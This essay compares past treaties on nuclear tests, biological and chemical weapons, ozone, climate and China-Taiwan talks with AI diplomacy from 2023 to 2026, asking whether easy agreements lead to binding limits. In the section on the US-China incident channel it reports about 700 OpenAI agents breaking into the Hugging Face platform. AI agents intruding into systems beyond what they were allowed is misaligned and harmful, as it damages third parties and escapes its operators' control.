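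A forum that starts with weak rules may also adopt stronger ones later. From 1954 to 1978, tankers discharged several times more oil at sea than international rules allowed, and by some measures 30 times more. The UN shipping body responsible for those rules, now called the International Maritime Organization, then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Port inspectors could see whether a ship had these tanks and could detain it if it did not, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect.

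### How to recognise crowding out

To tell whether crowding out has happened in a particular case, one needs to know what governments were prepared to do before they signed the easy agreement.

| What to look at | Evidence of crowding out | Evidence that limits were never possible |
|---|---|---|
| Positions beforehand | The governments whose consent was essential were seriously discussing limits | At least one of them had ruled limits out |
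| Who cites the easy agreement as a reason to wait | Former supporters of limits | Governments that had always opposed limits |
| Later bargaining | A state withdraws a concession after getting what it wanted | Each side's position stays the same |
| Staff and money | Governments move them from work on limits to the new forum | Nobody was working on limits |
| Public support for limits | It falls most among people who have heard about the easy agreement | It was low already, or does not change |

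When a leading opponent of limits proposes the easy agreement and then argues for a mandate without powers, its motive is fairly clear. But this doesn't show that the easy agreement prevented limits, because an opponent that powerful might have blocked them anyway. A change of mind among former supporters of limits is much better evidence, since the easy agreement would have prevented limits by removing their support.

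Researchers could test for relief of pressure now, with a survey experiment. They could randomly divide voters or legislative staff into three groups. The first would hear nothing about a new AI hotline, the second would hear about it, and the third would hear about it and be told that it limits nothing. Researchers would then ask everyone about training limits. Lost linkage would be harder to detect, because the best evidence is a record of what each government was ready to concede, and governments usually keep such records secret for decades.

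## Negotiations that settled the easy part first

We can at least learn from older treaties what happened after governments settled the easy part of a subject and put off the rest. They did so with nuclear tests, biological and chemical weapons, the ozone layer, the climate, and relations between China and Taiwan. The harder agreement followed within three years in one case and has never been reached in another. The comparison below covers what governments left out, whether they had promised to keep negotiating, what happened to public and official pressure, how long the next step took, and why.

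### Nuclear tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. Each could detect an explosion in the air from far away by sampling radioactive debris, but a small underground test could pass for an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspections. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would discover how much it had exaggerated its number of usable weapons. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven.

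According to the Nuclear Museum, the three governments met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and still could not agree on verification. They removed the need for inspections by leaving out underground tests, and on 5 August they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In the preamble they said they were determined to keep negotiating towards an end to all tests, but they set no date.

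Yearly figures in *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006* give these totals for the three countries:

| Tests by the US, the Soviet Union and Britain | 1945–1963 | 1964–1992 |
|---|---|---|
| In the air or under water | 457 | 0 |
| Underground | 136 | 1,199 |
| All tests | 593 | 1,199 |
| Average per year | 31 | 41 |

The three governments stopped testing in the air and under water but tested more often than before. The comparison doesn't show that the treaty caused the increase, because the earlier average includes the first years of the nuclear age and a pause of almost three years from 1958. France and China stayed out of the treaty and carried out another 69 tests in the air. The Nuclear Museum quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who thinks the treaty did little to limit the arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

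The treaty also removed the public's main reason for objecting to tests. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* explains that public fear of radioactive fallout had forced governments to negotiate. Once the tests moved underground there was much less fallout, and the protest movement shrank. Officials also had less reason to pursue a full ban. Kennedy saw the treaty as a first step towards disarmament, but to win the support of American military leaders his administration promised them a vigorous programme of underground tests, which a full ban would have prohibited.

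This is the best evidence among the five cases that an easy agreement can reduce the pressure for a hard one. Even so, a full ban was probably not achievable in 1963. The dispute over inspections had blocked it for five years, and many American senators would have opposed it.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. When other countries proposed in 1988 to extend the 1963 treaty to all tests, the United States strongly opposed the change, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)*. Seismologists could by then detect much smaller explosions than in 1963, but verification was no longer the only obstacle, because the American government also wanted to keep testing. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1991 and the United States in 1992, and negotiations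 on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in 1994.

Technical work had continued through much of the delay. From 1976, a group of scientists from both blocs designed and tested a worldwide network for exchanging seismic data, and negotiators in the 1990s based their monitoring system on it. The group could not bring a ban closer, but its work saved time once governments wanted one.

The negotiating conference in Geneva worked by consensus and failed to reach it, according to *30 years later* (2026), an article from IPPNW, a federation of doctors who campaign against nuclear weapons. Supporters therefore took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996, 33 years after the partial ban.

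The treaty is still not in force. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports 179 ratifications. But 44 named states must ratify before the treaty takes effect, and nine of them have not, including the United States and China. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. Countries have still mostly acted as if the treaty bound them. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists only six tests since 1998, all by North Korea.

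That restraint is now at risk, partly because of the question that negotiators set aside in 1963. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, explains in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the treaty allows short-notice inspections only once it is in force. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small test in June 2020. The monitoring data are inconclusive, and nobody can send inspectors to check. President Trump has threatened to resume American tests "on an equal basis". *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports a warning from the UN's disarmament chief that new tests could set off an arms race.

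### Biological and chemical weapons

In the late 1960s, governments were discussing biological and chemical weapons together when Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. Most armies had little use for biological weapons, since germs act slowly and can infect the side that releases them. In 1969 the United States renounced them without waiting for other countries. Chemical weapons were harder to negotiate because both superpowers held large stocks and had trained their troops to use them. The Soviet Union at first insisted on negotiating over both kinds together, but agreed in 1971 to separate them.

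The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons but gave nobody the power to check compliance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the convention relies on states' own commitments and voluntary exchanges of information, with no formal process for inspections. Unlike the test ban, it bound the parties, in Article IX, to continue negotiating in good faith towards an early agreement on another issue, chemical weapons, though again without a date.

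The Soviet Union joined the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only when senior scientists defected, the first of them in 1989. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the violation went undetected because the convention depended on states to report on themselves.

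The biological ban had seemed easy partly because American officials thought the weapons were nearly useless. Soviet leaders evidently disagreed, but they could sign anyway because they didn't have to reveal anything. A government that took their signature as a sign of good faith would have been wrong. Much the same could happen if rivals agreed not to build a kind of AI system that one of them considered worthless and the other secretly wanted.

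The chemical negotiations took 21 years, and the duty to continue them contributed little, if anything, to their success. It kept the subject on the agenda in Geneva, but for most of those years the superpowers would not accept each other's terms for inspection. Three things changed in the 1980s. Iraq used poison gas against Iran and then against its own Kurdish citizens, which showed that the danger was real and spreading. In 1987 Gorbachev's government accepted inspections at short notice, a year after it had agreed in Stockholm to such inspections of military exercises. Chemical companies, which worried about their trade secrets and reputation, helped work out rules they could accept.

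Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it came into force in 1997. Its organisation has 193 member states and can inspect factories routinely or investigate an accusation. Wasil and colleagues point out that Syria used chemical weapons after joining and did not fully cooperate with inspectors. But by 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles under international supervision.

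The subject that governments postponed as too hard therefore got a much stronger treaty than the easy one did. The biological convention still has no inspections. Its members negotiated a way to verify it, but the United States rejected the result in 2001, partly to protect companies' proprietary information. Settling the easy part early did not prevent a good agreement on the hard part, but it left the easy part with a weak treaty that governments have been unable to strengthen for more than fifty years.

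### The ozone layer

The ozone agreements began with a framework convention and left specific targets to protocols, an approach that governments have used mainly in environmental law, according to *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools* (2009).

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its parties to research and cooperation to protect the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. It did not limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that scientists suspected of destroying ozone. Governments had tried to agree on limits at the same time. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a ban on most spray cans that used CFCs, which several of them already had. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity like its own, which would have cost its producers little because they had capacity to spare. When the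 two sides could not agree, they passed a resolution asking for talks to continue and for a conference to adopt a protocol, if possible in 1987.

Governments met that date by signing the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996, with an interim cut to a quarter of the 1986 level. The world has since phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol controls.

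Supporters of framework conventions often cite this success, but other causes may explain most of it. The most famous is the ozone hole, a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that British scientists reported in May 1985, two months after governments signed the Vienna Convention. The discovery attracted attention, but scientists had not yet established what caused the hole, and negotiators mostly left it out of their discussions. The first strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was responsible came out two weeks after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The hole therefore better explains why governments tightened the protocol in 1990 and 1992 than why they agreed to it in the first place.

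Substitutes made the cuts affordable. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it could develop alternatives within about five years if regulation created a market for them. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* recounts that some companies that had lobbied against the Montreal Protocol went on to develop profitable substitutes. By the early 1990s these companies wanted stricter rules, which would enlarge their market. This is the clearest example among the five cases of an agreement creating its own supporters, but the binding limits in the Montreal Protocol created them, since the Vienna Convention had not given companies anything new to sell.

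The protocol also banned members from importing the controlled substances from non-members. A country that refused to join risked losing customers, and companies had less to gain by moving production there. The same paper cites studies that found these restrictions gave several countries enough reason to join, and another that disputes this. In 1990 the parties also set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change, and China and India joined soon afterwards. This makes it difficult to separate the effect of the trade restrictions from that of the fund.

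CFCs were an unusually favourable problem to negotiate over. American government estimates suggested that the United States, the largest producer, would gain by cutting CFCs even if no other country did, because it would avoid so many cases of skin cancer. Limiting them was therefore not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. Governments that concluded they would gain by limiting AI training, even if no others did, would also move quickly from principles to limits, whatever kind of agreement they had started with.

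### The climate

Climate negotiators copied the ozone agreements. The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change set the aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate and required countries to report their emissions, but it included no binding limits. Industrial countries accepted only a loosely worded aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

The convention required its parties to review, at their first conference, whether the industrial countries' commitments were adequate. At that conference, held in Berlin in 1995, they decided the commitments were inadequate and gave themselves two years to negotiate a protocol. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set binding emissions targets for industrial countries, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012.

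The timetable worked, but the protocol did not bind the countries that mattered most. The Berlin conference had already decided that developing countries, including China, would have no new obligations. Five months before Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty on those terms, and the United States never ratified. The protocol came into force only in 2005. The countries that kept to it through 2012 met their targets, but for many former communist countries this took no effort, because their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990. Downs and colleagues warned against treating this kind of compliance as evidence that an agreement is deep.

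In the Paris Agreement of 2015, almost every country agreed to submit a climate plan every five years. Each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States has left the agreement twice, most recently in January 2026.

Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement rose by more than two-thirds between 1992 and 2025, from about 22.5 billion tonnes to a record of about 38 billion. Their growth has slowed, from around 2% a year in the decade before the Paris Agreement to less than 1% in the decade after. The agreement may be one reason, but cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries are another, and countries would have bought these in large numbers without it.

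Public pressure for climate action rose before the Copenhagen conference of 2009 and again with the school strikes of 2018 and 2019, long after governments could point to a convention, a protocol and an annual conference. Relief of pressure after the easy agreement is therefore a poor explanation for the weak results, and the cost of giving up fossil fuels is a better one. A few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, whereas fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of its energy. Each country also pays for its own emissions cuts, while the benefits go to everyone.

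### China and Taiwan

The leaders of China and Taiwan adopted the strategy of settling easy issues first more explicitly than any of the treaty negotiators. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory, and the two sides had held no formal talks for almost a decade when Ma Ying-jeou became Taiwan's president in May 2008. The Mainland Affairs Council's *Current Situation, Future Prospects, Mainland Policy, 2nd Chiang-Chen Talks* (2008) describes his government's plan to negotiate easier issues before harder ones and economic issues before political ones, so that the two sides could gain experience and build mutual trust.

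At first this went very well. Within a month of Ma's inauguration, the two sides had agreed on weekend charter flights and tourist visits. By the end of September 2008, airlines had made 468 of the charter flights. A year into Ma's term, there were more than 270 direct flights a week, according to Chu's *Rapprochement in the Taiwan Strait* (2009). In 2010 the two sides signed a trade agreement that cut tariffs on 539 Taiwanese products. In all, they held 11 rounds of high-level talks and signed 23 agreements in under eight years, according to *President Ma and Vice President Wu attend forum to mark 25th anniversary* (Taiwan's Office of the President, 2016).

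The conditions that neofunctionalists look for were mostly present. By 2007 more than 70% of Taiwan's public favoured more economic exchange with the mainland. Chu listed property owners, hospitals, banks, hotels and organic farmers among the groups that expected to gain. But Chu warned that the strategy could not last long, because negotiators might soon run out of easy issues.

In June 2013 the two sides signed an agreement to open many service industries to each other's investors. On 18 March 2014 protesters led by students occupied Taiwan's legislature to stop its ratification, and on 30 March more than 100,000 people demonstrated outside the presidential office. *Taiwan and China Agree to Enhance Communication* (Southerland, 2014) reports that the protesters objected to secretive negotiations and feared for small businesses and for Taiwan's independence from Chinese influence. The occupiers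 left after 23 days, once the speaker had promised that the legislature would not return to the agreement until there was a law to oversee such agreements. The services agreement never took effect. The two sides had signed 21 agreements by the time the occupation ended, but only two more before Ma left office in 2016.

Political talks never began. Ma had raised the idea of a peace agreement during his 2011 election campaign, and the public reacted badly. Romberg's *Sunshine Heats Up Taiwan Politics, Affects PRC Tactics* describes any life left in the idea of political talks after the protests as "clearly on life support". In November 2015 Ma and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Singapore, the first such meeting in 66 years. They agreed on a hotline between the two sides' agencies and some practical measures for students and travellers. Four months later Ma said there was probably no way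 to settle sovereignty for the time being. After his party lost power to one that rejected Beijing's formula for talks, China suspended official contact, including the hotline.

Spillover failed here partly because people in Taiwan expected it to lead to unification, which they did not want. Southerland explains that Taipei wanted trade with China to open the way to trade with the rest of Asia, while Beijing wanted it to bind Taiwan closer and lead to unification. Romberg adds that the protests drew on a wider fear that economic ties were making unification inevitable. Each new agreement brought unification nearer, so support for the easy steps fell as they succeeded. Hoffmann had expected governments to become more watchful as integration advanced, but in Taiwan voters became watchful before the government did.

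Beijing also used the order of negotiations to its advantage. According to Romberg, it insisted on finishing the economic agreements with Taiwan before considering Taiwan's membership of regional trade groups, which was what Taipei wanted most.

This evidence alone does not show that the policy failed. Most people in Taiwan wanted to keep the political status quo, so the absence of political talks suited them, and tension in the strait was low for eight years. But the disagreement over sovereignty did not narrow. The two sides wanted opposite things, and no sequence of agreements on flights and tariffs could have given both what they wanted.

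### The five cases compared

| Case | What the easy agreement left out | Promise to go on | Pressure afterwards | Time to the harder agreement | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1963 | Underground tests | Stated aim, no date | Fell with the fallout | 33 years, and still not in force | Armed forces wanted tests until the Cold War ended |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Chemical weapons, and any inspections | Binding duty, no date | Low until Iraq used gas | 21 years | Iraq's attacks and Soviet acceptance of inspections |
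| Ozone, 1985 | Limits on CFCs | Non-binding resolution, target of 1987 | Rose with the ozone hole | 2.5 years | Large gains, few producers and affordable substitutes |
| Climate, 1992 | Binding limits on emissions | Duty to review at the first conference | Rose and fell several times | 5.5 years to Kyoto, which left out the largest emitters | High costs, and benefits shared with everyone |
| China and Taiwan, 2008 | Sovereignty and security | Only on economic subjects | Turned against further agreements | No political talks by 2016 | Opposite aims |

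The legal strength of the promise to continue had little to do with how soon the next agreement came. The biological convention contained a binding duty and its parties took 21 years, while the ozone negotiators had only a resolution and took less than three. Governments met both of the deadlines they set themselves, which suggests that deadlines are more useful than legal duties. But governments tend to set a deadline when they already expect to agree, so the deadline may be more a sign of willingness than a cause of progress. The Kyoto negotiators also met their deadline with a treaty that the US Senate had already rejected in principle.

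Whether public pressure for a further agreement lasted depended on what the easy agreement fixed. The partial test ban removed most of the fallout, which voters had noticed, but left the arms race, which most of them did not see from day to day. The Vienna Convention did not reduce the harm to the ozone layer, so people had good reason to demand more when the ozone hole appeared. An AI agreement that stopped the most visible accidents without affecting the development of more powerful systems would resemble the test ban. Preventing those accidents would still be right, just as it was right to keep radioactive fallout out of children's milk, even if it weakened the pressure for a further agreement.

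In all four treaty cases, the result seems to have depended mainly on what governments wanted by the time they faced the harder subject. Ozone and climate show this most clearly because negotiators used almost the same legal design for both, but governments found it cheap to limit ozone-depleting chemicals and expensive to limit greenhouse gases. The easy agreements had more influence on the form of later agreements and on how quickly governments could act once they were willing.

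### What larger samples add

Five cases are too few to show how often easy agreements lead to hard ones. These five are well known because something dramatic followed, or conspicuously did not, and a different selection would give a different impression. People can also disagree about whether the 1996 test ban or the Kyoto Protocol was a success. Even if a researcher had picked the five at random and counted three as successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

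Larger studies of environmental treaties address a slightly different question. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examines why some of 647 agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015 gained stricter rules and new members while others stayed as they were. Parties had amended the Montreal Protocol 19 times by 2018, and 151 more states had joined it since it took effect. Governments have amended the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species 22 times, but they have never amended the 1950 convention on protecting birds or the 1973 agreement on polar bears.

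The paper scores each agreement on how much it restricts trade, using 28 types of provision, such as a ban on importing hazardous waste. Agreements with more restrictions later had more amendments and more new members. The paper proposes two reasons, both illustrated by the Montreal Protocol: companies that profit from the rules lobby for stricter ones, and companies in countries outside the agreement press their governments to join so that they can keep trading. The paper also cites a study by Laurens and others, which found that parties more often amend agreements that have a decision-making body and a procedure for amendment. It treats these features as making change possible more than causing it.

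This is useful evidence that modest agreements can grow. It does not show that trade restrictions caused the growth, because governments that are serious about a problem are more likely both to restrict trade and to strengthen the rules later. Counting amendments is also a crude way to measure depth. Governments have amended the 1946 whaling convention 70 times, yet for decades they set quotas so high that several whale populations collapsed. The sample also includes only signed treaties, so it leaves out negotiations in which an easy agreement on one subject was followed by no treaty on a harder one, as happened between China and Taiwan.

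If the paper is right about companies, the content of the first agreement matters more than how easy it is to reach. A glossary or a hotline would not create a group of companies that profit from expanding the agreement, but a rule about buying chips could. Suppose members agreed to buy advanced AI chips only from makers whose products could report their location. Those makers would gain from extending the rule to more countries and more kinds of chip, and would have the money to lobby for it.

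## What AI diplomacy from 2023 to 2026 shows

Governments began negotiating about the most advanced AI in November 2023. In just over three years, they have produced declarations, forums and a warning channel, but have not agreed to any limits on AI development. Ozone negotiators took slightly less time to get from a framework convention to binding limits.

### Summits and safety institutes

The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. They agreed to meet again and backed a scientific report on AI safety, which experts have since updated. The declaration did not require any government or company to change its plans.

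At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish rules for handling dangerous models. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union also said they aimed to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before a third summit. China attended but did not sign. The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, set no thresholds. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries, including the United States, endorsed a declaration of voluntary cooperation.

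Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled, while the focus moved from catastrophic risk towards access and economic benefits. The deadline set in Seoul did not work as deadlines had for ozone and climate. One likely reason is that a new American president took office three weeks before the Paris summit.

The safety institutes had a similar history. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of safety institutes, without China. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the network also dropped "safety" from its name, and it now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science. But the testing continued. In May 2026 the American centre agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI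 to evaluate their models before deployment (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). This is fairly good evidence for the premise of product, since a technical office kept working after the policy that created it had ended.

### Two steps between Washington and Beijing in 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks before President Biden left office.

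In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, in both governments' written accounts, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise in 2022, so the statement required nothing new of Washington, and China had little reason to let a machine launch its missiles. The statement included no means of checking compliance and no promise of further talks. The Geneva meeting six months earlier may not have contributed much, because American officials had already been urging China to make such a pledge before it took place.

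### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China did not hold another official AI dialogue for 28 months. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed one in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying the output of American models. China called the accusation groundless. Twelve days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue was now in place and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

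*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the two teams discussed AI during trade consultations. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry then announced that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI. Calling it the first ignores the earlier Geneva talks, and this omission suggests that little from a single meeting carries over when the government and the ministry involved change.

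Both governments published the results of Xi's state visit to Washington. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight. The countries agree to a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November 2026, and to a communication channel for AI incidents. The AI passage in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical, except that it schedules the next exchange "by" November and uses the term "Super Intelligence (SI)" instead of AI.

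CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese text, however, uses "AI" throughout. Terminology should be the easiest AI issue to settle, but the two governments did not agree on what to call the technology. The difference could matter later because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. If a treaty restricted "super intelligence" and one party read the term as Trump does, the restriction would, on that reading, cover all AI, including spam filters.

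The governments were more precise about trade than about AI. The same Chinese text gives a figure of $30 billion for mutual tariff cuts, but neither government published a definition of an AI incident or a time limit for reporting one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

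An incident in July 2026 shows how much the agreement's published wording leaves open. About 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chinese companies publish models there, so the Chinese government had an interest in knowing whether the agents had tampered with them. But the US government could reasonably have decided that an attack on an American company did not threaten China's national security. Under the published wording, it would have complied whether it called the same day or said nothing. The two governments have agreed on the easy part of incident notification and put off the part that covers incidents a state might prefer not to disclose.

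### What the leaders wrote down in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned against "illusions about the differences" between them. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, confirms the restrictions.

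The written Chinese record of the 19 November meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's recommendation rather than a joint commitment, although it does report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on AI guardrails, but nothing in Xinhua's account supports this.

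Bessent made a larger claim on American television the next day. He said the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview he described the agreement as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". A rule for any military decision would affect air defences that fire faster than a person can react, and might hamper both armed forces. A rule for launching major operations would change almost nothing, since governments already make those decisions themselves. Xinhua's account mentions neither version, and no agreed text shows which one Xi accepted, if either.

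EconoTimes described the November talks as still due on 17 November. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks mentions a session of the dialogue or any use of the incident channel, so these reports don't show that the session took place or that the channel works.

Trump also argued against international rules while in Shenzhen. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. Bloomberg quoted Trump telling other leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", although he accepted that AI's bad elements needed to be managed carefully.

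### Agreements among larger groups

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states as well as companies, researchers and civil society. Participants had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked help building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments are evidently more worried about lacking AI themselves than about other countries having too much of it.

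The Dialogue has no power to set rules, so it resembles what Dimitrov calls an empty institution. But it is temporary, since the General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and it works with a 40-member scientific panel that has a three-year mandate. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. At a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some participants saw the Geneva session as the first real opportunity for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract.

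The panel's figures suggest that a limit would not need so many parties at first. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, so a limit between the two would cover about 90% of it. But the imbalance makes a limit harder to negotiate, because the United States would be asked to slow down while holding five times as much computing power as China.

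They also bear on the premise about time. The panel reports that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 in the ten months between the Dialogue's two sessions. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year. His deadline falls about six months after the last Dialogue session the General Assembly has authorised.

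Smaller groups have formed around the two main rivals, the United States and China. In June the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring rapid growth in AI. In July, 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. An easy agreement can also lose its sponsors' attention. Leaders of the G7 group of large democracies left their own reporting framework for AI developers out of their June summit texts, only weeks after their ministers had updated it.

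On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. Testing could hurt the companies if it revealed a serious fault, but they can decide when it is appropriate. The text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

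Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for much longer. In 2019 the members of a UN convention on conventional weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to produce a text, leaving open whether it would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The principles evidently did not end demand for something stronger, but governments took seven years after endorsing them to decide to begin drafting.

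### What each step cost and what followed

| Step | Cost to those who agreed | Commitment to go further | Deeper agreement so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | None | To meet again | Company promises in Seoul, but no thresholds |
| US–China talks in Geneva, 2024 | Almost none | None | Nuclear statement, with no clear link to the talks |
| US–China nuclear statement, 2024 | Almost none | None | Possibly the military pledge that Bessent reported |
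| Network of safety institutes, 2024 | Staff and money | None | None |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Little | One more session | None |
| US–China dialogue and channel, September 2026 | None until a state has bad news to report | One exchange by or in November | None in writing |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Some, for companies whose models fail a test | None | None |
| Autonomous weapons decision, November 2026 | Little so far | A draft within two years | None |

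An untrustworthy government could have signed every text in the table that was open to it, so the US–China agreements give Washington and Beijing very little reason to trust each other more than they did in 2023.

The evidence that AI talks can be kept separate from other disputes is better than one might expect. The September talks went ahead after the accusations of copying, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead after the new chip restrictions. But the two governments have kept only the substance of the AI talks separate. Bessent and He handle both AI and tariffs, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The AI dialogue still has nothing like the separate annual review that protected the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea.

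Keeping the subjects apart also has a drawback. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, so the United States could offer them in exchange for a verified limit on training. Instead it tightened the controls, and Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China objects to safety measures that would stop it catching up. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, warned that safety must not become a reason to deny countries technology.

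### Foundations or substitutes

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes the most persuasive case for the incident channel. He told Lim and Kok that it requires only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. Named contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents would help each side establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. His case relies on these arrangements, which can survive suspicion between the two countries, but the published texts contain none of them. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, also in Beijing, makes a similar argument about the September summit as a whole. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), he sees the working groups and military contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

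George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, puts more emphasis on trust. He told Lim and Kok that the two sides would get to substance only after building trust, and that later meetings could take up AI weapons and the copying of models. In November he recommended farm trade to Ng as a "relatively easy" subject that could help build that trust. Soybean sales may well improve relations, but they are little evidence of whether either government would keep a promise to stop training a powerful model.

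Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, agrees that a warning system is easily achievable. He doubts the governments will use it well and expects "little will change" in the competition. He also points out that companies have no part in it. This is a serious gap, because a company will usually learn of an incident before its government does.

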